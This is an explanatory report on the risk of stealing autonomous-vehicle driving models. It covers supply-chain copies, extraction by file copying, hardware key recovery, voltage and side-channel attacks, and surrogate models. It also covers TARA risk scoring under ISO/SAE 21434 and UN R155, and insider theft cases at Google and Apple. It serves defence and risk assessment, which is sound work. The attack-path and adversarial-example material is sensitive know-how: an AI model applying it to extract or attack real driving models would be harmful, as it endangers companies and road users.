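# Managing the risk of model theft in autonomous vehicle supply chains

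## What can be stolen from a self-driving system, and who holds copies

A driving model is a trained neural network that a vehicle uses to perceive its surroundings, predict how other road users will move, or plan its path. Model theft means taking such a network, or building a working imitation of it, without the owner's permission. Security researchers use the term *model extraction* for rebuilding a model without being given a copy. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists model extraction among eight kinds of attack on a car's vision system.

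A valuable neural network is hard to protect in a car. The car has to detect pedestrians in real time, with or without a mobile signal, so the vehicle maker (the company that sells the finished vehicle and is responsible for its approval, known in the industry as the OEM) puts a copy of the network in every vehicle it sells. Buyers can take the vehicle apart, whereas a chatbot company can keep its model on its own servers and let customers see only the answers.

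Self-driving designs differ in how many networks there are to steal. In the pipeline that Gupta and Passerone describe, software filters, synchronises and merges data from cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Algorithms, some learned and some hand-written, then detect, classify and track objects and pass the results to separate planning and control software. "End-to-end" systems replace most of this with one large network. Xianming Liu, who heads autonomous driving at the Chinese car maker XPeng, said in Electrek's *Xpeng spends $500M/year on AI training to beat Tesla FSD* (2026) that the car takes in about two billion visual tokens (small units of encoded image) per second and needs perhaps 10 or 20 tokens to control the steering wheel and pedals. A thief who steals one perception network from a pipeline gets a single component, whereas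 the files of an end-to-end network contain most of the system's driving skill.

### The parts of a model and their worth

A network's architecture is the set of mathematical operations it applies to its input, and their order. The weights are the numbers in those operations, learned during training. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), a talk on stealing networks from small computers, compares the architecture to an encryption algorithm and the weights to its key. The weights are generally more valuable, because companies often publish their architectures, and a thief who has only the architecture still has to pay for the training. In the conference paper that followed the talk, Horvath and colleagues place much of the intellectual property in the exact parameters, meaning the weights. Someone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model and train it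 further for other roads or sensors.

A compiled model is the same network converted into a form that runs only on a particular kind of chip, and it is normally the version installed in the car. It is less valuable to a rival company than the original weights because it is hard to retrain or move to other hardware. It may be more valuable than the weights to someone who wants to know how the cars on the road will react to a strange object, since it is exactly what those cars run.

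Training data is the other large asset. XPeng's dataset had reached 110 million video clips by August 2026, according to CleanTechnica (2026). A thief with the data could train a new model of any design for any chip, but would have to buy the computing time. Copying 110 million clips unnoticed would also be much harder than copying one file of weights.

### From training cluster to scrapyard

In September 2026 Mercedes-Benz agreed to build the AI Driver of Wayve, a British company that makes driving software but no cars, into future vehicles, starting within two years. Wayve trained the system on NVIDIA infrastructure in Microsoft's Azure cloud and integrated it into Mercedes's hardware, operating system and map interfaces, according to *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026). During training, Wayve's researchers and the engineers who run its training jobs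 can access the model's weights. Some of the cloud provider's administrators may also have access, depending on the set-up.

Someone then has to fit the model to a vehicle. Wayve licenses its software directly to vehicle makers and gives them tools to customise the driving models for particular vehicles and brands, according to Business Chief's *What Wayve's $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders*. This may well require a form of the model that the customer can retrain. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, instead lets vehicle makers adjust the driving experience through a programming interface on top of its core software, according to its annual report for 2025. They should therefore hold less of the core software. But filing data at edgar.tools show that Mobileye sells mainly through Tier 1 suppliers, the companies that deliver parts and systems directly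 to vehicle makers, so another firm handles the product before the vehicle maker receives it.

The chip maker is involved next, because engineers need its conversion software to compile the model. Qualcomm has also pre-integrated Wayve's AI Driver with its Snapdragon Ride platform, so that vehicle makers can adopt the two together (Qualcomm, 2026). NVIDIA supplies the driving software itself for the new Mercedes S-Class. This stage also creates more copies, because each kind of chip needs its own compiled version, test benches and stored builds. CleanTechnica reported that XPeng sends versions of its model to cars with XPeng's own Turing chips and to older cars with NVIDIA's Orin.

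Factory workers need test and debug ports to load software and keys onto the driving computer, which runs the models in the vehicle. Developers and repair staff need these ports too. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) warn that if such ports stay accessible in the finished product, anyone with standard tools can read memory through them. Of the ten published attacks on automotive components that they reviewed, seven included a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation, so these mechanisms deserve at least as much attention as the encryption.

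After the sale, the update server holds the current version for the whole fleet, and usually earlier ones too. XPeng sends updates to more than 20 car models. *Glitching AP4*, a study of Tesla's Hardware 4 driving computer by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, found that Tesla's cars download encrypted weights from the company's cloud. Someone who administers such a server, or its keys, can reach more copies than someone who steals a car.

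Breier and Hou sort people with access to the car by how long they can hold the hardware. The owner has unlimited time and can buy spare units. A workshop has tools and authorised access for hours or days. A stranger who breaks into a parked car has minutes or hours, and can rarely remove a computer and put it back unnoticed. On the parts market, an analyst can buy a driving computer from a scrapped car and study it in a laboratory for as long as the work takes. If all cars of a type carry the same weights under the same key, the analyst can use any scrapped unit. Mobileye's driver-assistance products alone are in over 230 million vehicles, and no supplier can keep track of that many computers once the cars change hands.

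### Three kinds of theft

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its file, which may be on a training cluster, a partner's laptop or an update server. A copy from the developer's own storage contains the original weights, ready to run and retrain. A copy from a car may be unusable without a decryption key if the supplier has encrypted the file, but models in phone apps are often left unencrypted. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on models that run on users' devices, describes a 2019 study that unpacked 16,500 Android apps and found 211 neural networks, of which only 19.2% were encrypted. A later study of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of models had no protection. These figures do not apply directly to cars, because a car's storage is harder to reach than an app store.

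A thief who can't read the weights file can still try to recover the weights from the hardware. With physical access to the device, the thief can target the decryption key, the readable copy of the weights in memory, or a side channel, which is a physical trace of the computation such as radio emission. Tesla designed Hardware 4 so that decrypted weights never leave the secure memory of its neural-network processor. Kühnapfel and colleagues nevertheless list the key that encrypts the weights among the things an attacker can extract.

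Side channels are a slower way to steal a model. Horvath and colleagues worked on a small NVIDIA board running a network whose architecture they already knew. They estimated that recovering five million weights from its electromagnetic emissions would cost $50,000 to $60,000 in computing, or about one cent per weight. XPeng's current model has billions of weights, and at that rate each billion would cost $10 million or more, though cheaper computing and the trend towards less precise weights are lowering the cost. A stolen key opens the whole file whatever its size, so protecting the key is more urgent when the model is large.

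The third way is to train a surrogate model. The thief feeds inputs to the original, records its outputs, and trains a new network to reproduce them. This doesn't require copying the model file or breaking its encryption, but the result is an approximation, and the thief still has to pay for data, queries and training. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that tying a model to one device can make a copied file worthless without stopping an attacker who recovers usable weights or keeps querying the device.

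### Motives, and what a model costs

The commercial motive is to avoid the cost of development, which has grown greatly. Liu told Electrek in June 2026 that a reported training budget of 300 million RMB a month (about $41 million) was "roughly the truth". That is nearly $500 million a year on training alone, excluding the cars, the test drivers and most of the engineers. It pays for a whole programme with many versions, so it is not the price of one file. Mobileye spent $1,151 million on research and development in 2025, according to edgar.tools, and reported a further $530 million for the first half of 2026. Those totals cover the entire company, including its chips.

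People still cite a much smaller figure. In May 2024, Horvath and colleagues quoted it for Tesla's Autopilot, whose 48 networks took 70,000 GPU hours to train, or about $3.5 million. That figure describes an earlier generation of driving software, and XPeng now spends as much in under three days. Anyone who uses it today to decide how much protection a model deserves will set the budget far too low.

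Stealing a model's weights does not save a rival the full cost of developing the model. The rival still has to adapt the weights to different cameras and a different chip, and the stolen copy does not include any training the original developer does after the theft.

The other main motive is to rehearse attacks. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it, and researchers have made many for driving systems. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from a widely used object detector, and dirt-like patterns on the road that led a lane-centring system to steer left. With a copy of the model, an attacker can test thousands of such patterns offline and use only the best one on the road. Oesch and colleagues add that attacks built on an extracted or surrogate model are likely to work on other models for the same task. They also note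 that if every device in a fleet runs the same model, one extraction compromises all of them.

An attacker who only wants to rehearse an attack therefore needs less than someone who wants to sell a copy. A rough imitation may be enough, and the attacker has no product that the owner could later examine for signs of copying.

Some people extract models for neither reason. Kühnapfel and colleagues point out that access to Tesla's system lets third parties look for privacy violations and investigate accidents. To the company, these intrusions look the same as the others, at least at first.

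### Who the attackers are

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States define four attacker profiles for models that run on devices in the field. The first four rows of the table list these profiles, with examples added from the car industry. The last two rows add people the profiles don't cover.

| Attacker | Means | Example | Likely theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Chooses inputs and observes the outputs that the device normally gives | A driver who records how the car reacts to staged scenes | Surrogate model |
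| Software control | Controls an application, driver or operating system outside the protected part of the computer | An intruder who breaks in over the network | Stored files; a better surrogate from more precise outputs |
| Device capture | Holds the device, reads its storage, tries debug ports, measures emissions, attempts limited fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it makes a useful mistake) | An owner, a workshop, a buyer of used parts | Compiled model, keys, weights |
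| Laboratory access | Can also open the chip's package and probe the circuits | A well-funded competitor or a state | Secrets that survive device capture |
| Insider | Has a legitimate account | A machine-learning engineer, a cloud administrator | Original weights, training code, data |
| Business partner | Receives files under a contract | A Tier 1 supplier, a chip maker's support team | Whatever the owner delivered |

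The four profiles run roughly from less access to more, but the order is not strict. Software alone can trigger some hardware faults, and holding a device does not automatically give a person control of its protected parts. A claim that a system "resists device capture" means little without the attacker's budget. Oesch and colleagues want any security claim to state that budget: how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices.

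They treat supply-chain compromise as a separate scenario, and in their main one they assume that the model's owner and its release process are trustworthy. That assumption is sensible for studying a captured drone but fits a car programme badly, because the insider and the partner get the most valuable form of the model with the least effort, and encryption in the vehicle does not stop them. The car's owner is also easy to miss as an attacker. Breier and Hou note that the industry's procedure for threat analysis and risk assessment rates harm to road users, so a person who attacks their own car can seem out of scope unless the company adds harm to its own assets.

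### Models that are already public

Some driving models are free to download. NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, on 4 August 2026. The model uses the car's recent motion and video from up to seven cameras to produce a planned path and a written account of its reasoning. Smaller models in the same family have 10 billion parameters. The licence, which NVIDIA has extended to the whole family, allows anyone to retrain the models, redistribute them and use them commercially. The family has passed 500,000 downloads.

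The full model is meant for the data centre. Developers train a compact model to reproduce the full model's outputs, a step called distillation, and run the compact model in the car. NVIDIA permits this, though it is technically close to how a thief trains a surrogate model.

A vehicle maker that starts from Alpamayo would waste money guarding the base model, which is already public. A rival's model may resemble its own simply because both were built on the same public model. The private parts are those the company added, which include the retraining on its own fleet's data, the distilled weights, and the compiled versions. Even these are less safe than they look, since Oesch and colleagues cite work on a system called TEESlice which showed that an attacker can exploit the public model from which a private one is derived. The company therefore has to decide which components of its driving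 software are secret before it can usefully count the copies.

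## Listing every copy and rating the risk

Once a company has decided which of its driving models are secret, it can list the copies and rate how easily someone could steal each one. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's standard for vehicle security engineering, includes a procedure for this rating called a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The procedure works reasonably well for model theft, but a company has to adapt it in a few places, and the results depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

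### The inventory

Each line of the inventory covers one copy, or one group of identical copies. Each line needs at least five entries: where the copy is, what form it is in, who can access it, who holds its decryption key, and when it will be deleted. The lines below cover one release of a fictional model.

| Location | Form | Who can reach it | Who holds the key | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
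| Training cluster at a cloud provider | Original weights and 40 intermediate saves | Model team, some cloud administrators | Developer | Saves: 30 days after release. Final weights: end of support |
| Engineers' workstations | Original weights | Eleven engineers | No key (plain file) | None set |
| Vehicle maker's adaptation team | Retrainable weights | Customer's engineers | Customer | End of project |
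| Chip maker's support desk | Uncompiled network, sent with a bug report | Support staff | No key (plain file) | None set |
| Update server | Compiled model, current and four earlier versions | Release team | Release team | When no car needs the version |
| 80,000 cars | Compiled model | Owners, workshops | Driving computer | Outside the company's control |
| Spare and scrapped driving computers | Compiled model | Parts dealers and their customers | Driving computer | Outside the company's control |

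The plain files on the workstations and at the support desk are the easiest risks to remove, since they only need to be deleted, but they are also easy to miss. A search by hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) finds only exact duplicates. Compiling or retraining a model changes the file, so each entry in the list should also state which earlier copy it came from. The list should include the intermediate saves from training too, since a late one may drive nearly as well as the released model.

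The key holder gets a separate column because encryption protects a copy only from people who lack the key. On the update server in the example, the release team has both the files and the key, so encryption would not stop a member of that team from stealing the model.

All 80,000 cars can share a line because they carry the same weights, even if each car has its own key.

Breier and Hou would have the company check three more things on every computer in the vehicle. For each secret key, it should find out whether the key is unique to one unit or shared, and where the unit stores and uses it. For each decision to start software, accept an update or open a debug port, it should find out where the chip makes the decision and which other protections rely on it. It should also check the actual state of the debug and programming ports on production units of every variant. These checks cost little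 compared with a specialist hardware evaluation.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

A vehicle maker has to do some of this work anyway. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a new type of vehicle in the countries that apply it. The maker must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle's parts, their interactions and their links to outside systems. Annex 5 lists threats that the assessment must consider, including several that concern model theft. The approval authority must refuse approval if the maker has left out any of the listed threats.

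| Row in Annex 5 | Threat | Matching mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 19.1 | Extraction of copyright or proprietary software from the vehicle ("product piracy") | M7: access control to protect system data and code |
| 19.3 | Extraction of cryptographic keys | M11: security controls for storing keys, such as security modules |
| 1.1 and 3.1 | Staff who abuse their privileges on back-end servers | M1: controls on those servers to minimise the risk of insider attack |
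| 3.5 | Unintended sharing of data, for example through an administrator's error | M5: controls to prevent data breaches |
| 28.2 | Debug ports, certificates and passwords left over from development | M23: good practice in hardware and software development |

The weights of a driving model fit naturally under row 19.1 of Annex 5, and the key that encrypts them under row 19.3, although the annex does not mention neural networks by name. The insider rows fit less well because they are grouped under threats to back-end servers "related to vehicles in the field". An update server is clearly one of these, but a training cluster that never communicates with a car may not be, and an engineer's workstation is hardly a server. A vehicle maker could therefore work through every row of Annex 5 without assessing its most valuable copies of the model.

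The mitigations are also very general. M7 amounts to little more than "use access control". The regulation requires the maker to apply the listed mitigations that are relevant to the risks it has identified, and to find another where a listed one is not enough. A model's protection therefore depends on the maker's own rating of the risk. Outside scrutiny also depends on that rating, because the authority tests a sample of the security measures and concentrates on risks that the maker rated high.

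A complete inventory would also be very useful to a thief. UNECE divides the documents into a formal package, which the maker files with the authority, and additional material, which the maker may keep if inspectors can examine it. The formal package must include the outcome of the risk assessment, but the detailed list of copies and keys can probably stay with the maker. The maker must keep any material it shows to inspectors until at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

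### The steps of a TARA

Analysts begin by defining the "item", the system under study. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) includes in this definition the item's boundary, functions, components and their connections, and any security assumptions. For model theft the boundary matters most, because if it stops at the car, the analysis will leave out the risk from an engineer with access to the original weights.

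Next, the analysts name each asset and the property that needs protection, in this case the confidentiality of the planning model's weights. They then describe the damage that losing this confidentiality would cause. A rival might sell a car that drives equally well, or an attacker might use the copy to find a road marking that makes the cars swerve.

A threat scenario states how the asset loses its protection, for example "an outsider obtains the weights", without naming a technique. Breier and Hou insist on this because analysts who list "power analysis" as a threat tend to order laboratory tests of it while overlooking an open debug port. Techniques belong in the attack paths, which are the sequences of steps that take a particular attacker from a starting position to the asset.

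The analysts rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, and the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. Feasibility measures effort, not probability. The reason, according to *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the TARA software vendor itemis, is that attackers choose the path that requires the least effort. The easiest path therefore determines the rating of the whole threat scenario. Within a path, the efforts of all the necessary steps add up.

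A matrix then turns impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, severe impact with high feasibility gives 5, and major impact with high feasibility gives 4. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists the combinations that give 3: moderate impact with high feasibility, major with medium, and severe with low. At very low feasibility, severe impact gives only 2 and major impact gives 1. Negligible impact gives 1 even at high feasibility. The company then uses the risk value to decide how to treat the risk.

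### Scoring the effort

The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed, called attack potential, gives points for five things the attacker needs, and more points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
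| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Breier and Hou reproduce these values from Annex G of the standard, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) has the same thresholds and the same 17 and 19 points for the longest attacks. Other publications use a different time scale. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting give only 4 points for an attack of up to six months and 10 for one of up to three years. Pickford, Attale and colleagues give the same points in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats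 to Automotive Systems*. A five-month attack scores 17 points on one scale and 4 on the other, so a vehicle maker should ask which scale a supplier used before comparing ratings.

### Three ways to take one model

The ratings below are illustrative. The first row covers the original weights on the developer's systems, and the other rows cover the copy in the car.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
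|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer copies the repository | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | High |
| Voltage attack on a purchased driving computer, method unpublished | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| The same voltage attack, method published | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | High |
| Electromagnetic recovery of all weights | 19 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 38 | Very low |

The engineer needs less than a day, an ordinary computer and a work account that is always open. The 7 points are for knowing where the repository is and how to use it, which is confidential information. If the company restricted that information to a handful of people, an analyst might award 11 points instead, raising the total to 14 and lowering the feasibility to medium. But the theft would be just as easy for an engineer in that handful, who already has the information. It makes more sense to score only what the attacker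 still has to find out, which is nothing for this engineer, so the total falls to 3.

In the voltage attack, someone buys a driving computer on the parts market and disturbs its power supply so that the chip skips a security check. The window of opportunity is unlimited because the attacker owns the unit. A team new to the chip has to find out where and when to disturb it, so the rating of 27 is based on an expert needing one to six months. Once somebody publishes the method, a proficient person with the same equipment might need a week, and the rating drops to 8 even though the car hasn't changed.

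The "very low" rating is unreliable even before publication. For a voltage attack on an authorisation check in a chip without special countermeasures, Breier and Hou assume that the first attacker needs no more than a month. Their total of 14 means medium feasibility. The difference between 14 and 27 comes entirely from the time scale, which jumps by 13 points at the one-month mark, and hardly anyone can predict the duration of an unknown attack that precisely.

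Researchers described a voltage attack on Tesla's driving computer in *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a 2023 talk at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. When Kühnapfel and colleagues moved on to the next hardware generation, they found the attack "mostly the same". A publication can therefore make an attack easier on a computer it doesn't cover.

For these reasons, Breier and Hou would rate every hardware step for a follower from the start, unless evidence shows that the attacker must repeat the difficult preparation on each unit. Cars stay in service for well over a decade, so followers have plenty of time.

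The electromagnetic measurements in the BarraCUDA attack took about ten days, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). But exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions is still an open challenge, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), so the attack is better scored at more than six months and several experts. With confidential knowledge (the network's architecture) and specialised equipment, that gives 38 points. Scoring it at ten days and one expert would give 21 points, or low feasibility, which is too pessimistic. The rating is much more robust than the one for the voltage attack, because the score would still be 29 with a single expert and no confidential knowledge. An approximate copy takes far fewer measurements and should have its own line in the assessment.

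Comparing the paths also helps the company decide what to work on first. In Breier and Hou's terms, one path dominates another if it leads to at least the same damage and requires no more of any of the five factors. The voltage attack dominates electromagnetic recovery, so there is little point in paying to study radio emissions before dealing with the voltage attack. Copying the repository does not dominate the voltage attack, because it takes inside knowledge that a buyer of used parts lacks, so the company has to deal with both.

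To rate a hardware attack "very low" is to claim that the chip resists it, whether or not anyone has checked. Breier and Hou accept that claim only with evidence, and the evidence they require depends on the impact and on how far a successful attack spreads. Stealing a key unique to one car affects only that car, while stealing the weights affects the whole fleet. If an attack affects the whole fleet and its impact is major or severe, they require test results from hardware representative of production, and a supplier's description of its countermeasures is not enough.

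### Whose loss counts

The risk value also depends on impact, which the standard rates by the safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences for road users. In the tables that Pickford and colleagues use, a financial impact is severe if it is catastrophic "for the affected road user". A driver loses nothing when a competitor copies the model in the car. An analyst who follows the tables literally will therefore rate the impact as negligible and give the theft of the company's most expensive asset a risk value of 1, however feasible it is.

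HEAVENS, an older rating scheme still common in the industry, defines financial impact as loss to the organisation. Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies against the standard, point out that HEAVENS differs from the standard in this respect. UNECE also defines risk as potential harm "to the organization or to an individual", so a TARA that ignores the company's own losses fits poorly with the regulation it is supposed to support.

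The company can fix this by adding an impact category for its own assets and defining the levels in advance. The standard allows extra categories if the company justifies them. Losing the original weights of the current model might count as severe, the current compiled model as major, and a superseded version as moderate. Losing a public base model would be negligible. On that scale, the engineer's copying gets a risk value of 5. The voltage attack rises from 1 to 4 when its method becomes public, and electromagnetic recovery stays at 1.

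Theft can also endanger road users if the thief tests adversarial examples on the copy. Breier and Hou hold that disclosing a key affects safety only if the key opens a path to a safety-relevant function, and the same test seems right for a model. If the analysts can describe how a copy would help someone cause a crash, the damage may be severe even in the standard's own categories, in which case the published voltage attack has a risk value of 5. They should record this as a separate damage scenario because it may call for different countermeasures.

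### Methods and analysts that disagree

The two other methods in the standard are quicker, and for a device in a stranger's hands they are nearly useless. One looks only at the attacker's distance: network access means high feasibility, adjacent access medium, local access low, and physical access very low. The other borrows four numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scheme for grading software flaws, and multiplies them:

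E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the access route, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for any user action it needs. Breier and Hou calculated that E is at most 0.91 for a physical attack, because V is 0.20 and C, P and U cannot exceed 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. Any E up to 1.05 counts as very low, so an open debug port that exposes a key for the whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip.

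Under either method, the voltage attack would have a risk value of 1 both before and after publication. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly act on risks of 3 or higher, so a company following this practice would not act on the attack.

HEAVENS errs in the other direction. It has no factor for elapsed time and scores each of the other four factors from 0 to 3. The voltage attack gets 3 points before publication and 2 after, and both totals mean high feasibility under the conversion that Röttgermann and colleagues propose. They compared the two schemes over all 256 combinations of the shared factors. The ratings agreed in 189 cases, and HEAVENS rated feasibility one level higher in most of the rest and one level lower in 12. But to make the comparison possible, they calculated elapsed time from the other four factors, so they could not have found disagreements over attacks that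 are hard because they take a long time.

Analysts who use the same method can differ just as much. Pickford and colleagues gave 31 points, or very low feasibility, to an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to bypass a vehicle computer's boot password. Breier and Hou gave the same kind of attack 11 points, or high feasibility. Both teams gave 1 point for time and 6 for expertise. The 20-point gap comes from the window of opportunity (10 against 0), knowledge (7 against 0) and equipment (7 against 4). Breier and Hou assumed the attacker was an owner working on their own car, which is usually the right assumption for model theft too.

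None of the five factors reflects whether anyone would notice the attack. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated a lane-keeping system under several attacks. Under the standard's matrix, an attack that seven monitors almost entirely missed got a risk value of 5, the same as each of four cruder attacks that at least one monitor caught. They propose multiplying the risk by the share of the attack that the best monitor misses.

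That formula does not carry over directly to theft, which usually produces no alarms to count, but it still matters whether the company would notice. An engineer who copies a repository may leave a trace in an access log, while someone who has bought a driving computer can work on it for months without alerting the company. A "would anyone notice?" column beside the risk value would record this difference.

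### Ratings go out of date

Attacks nearly always become more feasible over time, as itemis notes, because new tools and published attacks reduce the effort. Under the regulation, the vehicle maker must have a process for keeping its risk assessment current. At least once a year, it must also report its monitoring results to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. Waiting for the next annual report would be too slow if someone published an attack a week after the last one. Breier and Hou would reopen a decision whenever the architecture or the list of plausible attackers changes, a new key or security decision appears in the inventory, or someone publishes an attack on a component family that the car uses.

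Assumptions about secret knowledge also go out of date. In the simulation by ud din and Ahmed, a version of the attack built from confidential design data scored 21 points, or low feasibility. They then built an equally effective version from recordings of normal network traffic inside the car, and it scored 8, or high feasibility. The knowledge factor accounted for 7 of the 13 points' difference, and shorter time and lesser expertise accounted for the rest.

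The commercial impact may fall over the same period, because an old model is worth less to a competitor once a better one is out, but the safety impact does not fall while cars on the road still run the old version.

AI tools could change many ratings at once if they reduce the skill needed for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and marked the written results against the same seven points of understanding. Three models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, performed within one point of the ten best human analysts on both programs. They took about 11 minutes per program, whereas those analysts took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so no AI provider can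 refuse or notice its use for this work.

The programs were compact, and neither the people nor the models could run them. Larger software is harder to reverse engineer. The successful models tended to load as much code as possible and rarely went back to it, but some programs exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group, were too large for even a million-token window. An earlier survey, *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), concluded that human expertise remained central to such work. The newer experiment shows that this no longer holds for small programs, since the models worked alone. It does not show whether human expertise is still central for a complete driving computer, where part of the work involves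 probing the hardware at a bench.

If AI help lets a proficient person do what used to take an expert, the unpublished voltage attack drops from 27 points to 24 in the point table, which is low feasibility. If the attack still takes an expert but AI help lets them finish within a month, the total is 14, or medium. With both changes it is 11, which makes the attack highly feasible even before anyone publishes it. On this scale, speed matters more than skill here. Nobody has yet measured how much AI shortens an attack on automotive hardware, so it would be sensible to rate such paths with and without assumed AI help and see whether the risk treatment would change.

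### Choosing a treatment

Pickford and colleagues describe the standard's four ways to treat a risk. A company can avoid the risk by removing its cause, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it with someone else, or accept it.

Avoiding the risk gets too little attention in managing model theft. Deleting the plain files on the engineers' workstations removes that risk, whereas a new access system only reduces it. For the copies that engineers need, the company has to reduce the risk. If exporting the weights required a second person's approval, an analyst could reasonably change the window of opportunity rating from unlimited to difficult. The total for the engineer would rise from 10 to 20, the feasibility would fall from high to low, and the risk value would fall from 5 to 3. These ratings hold only if the second person checks the request.

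The company can counter the voltage attack by making the chip harder to disturb, which earns points only after tests confirm it, or by reducing what a successful attack is worth. Breier and Hou give an example in which every car of a type had the same diagnostic key. The proposed treatment replaced the key with certificates, so the car no longer contained the secret and two hardware evaluations became unnecessary. A self-driving car needs its model, but the developer can leave out parts the car doesn't need and keep the retrainable original elsewhere.

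Sharing a risk, through a contract or insurance, may bring compensation but will not make the model secret again. A company that shares or accepts a risk should record its reasons as what the standard calls a cybersecurity claim. For electromagnetic recovery, the claim could be that nobody has recovered a complete driving model this way and that the voltage attack is easier in every respect. The company would have to review the claim if someone publishes a full recovery on a similar chip, or once its own engineers have blocked the voltage attack.

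## Controlling access among the developer's own staff

An engineer who already has an account can copy a driving model's original weights more easily than any outsider. Companies and prosecutors in the United States have accused engineers of leaving Google, Apple and Tesla with valuable parts of a driving system, mostly circuit designs, technical documents and source code. None of these cases centered on trained weights, but most of the methods the engineers used would also have worked for weights.

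### How driving technology left with engineers

Anthony Levandowski led the lidar team in Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. Google kept its hardware designs on a password-protected server. Staff had to email an administrator for a login, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment*, and Google regularly audited the list of authorised users. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017), Levandowski put the software for reaching this server on his work laptop on 11 December 2015, then downloaded over 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes). On 14 December he attached a portable storage device for about eight hours. Waymo (2017) alleged that he then wiped the laptop. He resigned six weeks later, having just formed the first of two companies that together became known as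 Otto. Uber bought Otto in August 2016.

In December 2016, a year after the download, Waymo received a warning from outside the company when a lidar supplier apparently copied it by mistake on an email containing a drawing of an Otto circuit board, according to SC Magazine. Waymo sued Uber, and the judge made a preliminary finding, for an injunction, that Levandowski still had the files and that at least some probably contained trade secrets, as Courthouse News reported. The companies settled in February 2018 for $245 million in Uber shares, and Uber maintained throughout that Waymo's secrets never reached its servers or its development work, according to Gizmodo.

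Prosecutors later charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned an internal progress report, and admitted he had meant to use it to benefit himself and Uber. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

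Apple caught Xiaolang Zhang much faster. Zhang designed circuit boards for Apple's car project. On 30 April 2018, just after parental leave, he told his supervisor that he was resigning and, later in the meeting, that he was going to XPeng. The supervisor found him evasive and called in security staff, who collected his devices and cut off his access the same day. The next day Apple began reviewing its logs. In one database, Zhang had generated 3,390 rows of activity over the weekend before he resigned, compared with 1,484 in the nine months to March 2018. Camera footage showed him leaving the building that Saturday night with a large box. He had used AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless transfer, to send files to his wife's laptop, where one folder held about 40 gigabytes.

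This account comes from FBI agent Proudfoot's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), but Zhang admitted the main points in interviews with Apple and the FBI. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to one count of theft, involving a 25-page document that included circuit-board schematics. He received 120 days in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024).

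Prosecutors brought two other cases over the same project, and no verdict has been reported in either. In one, they allege that Weibao Wang took the project's entire source code in August 2016, and planning software and hardware descriptions around his last day in April 2018. Wang had accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company more than four months before he told Apple he was leaving. After he left, Apple reviewed its access logs and noticed that he had used sensitive files heavily. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, states in *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets* that he flew to China on the night agents searched his home.

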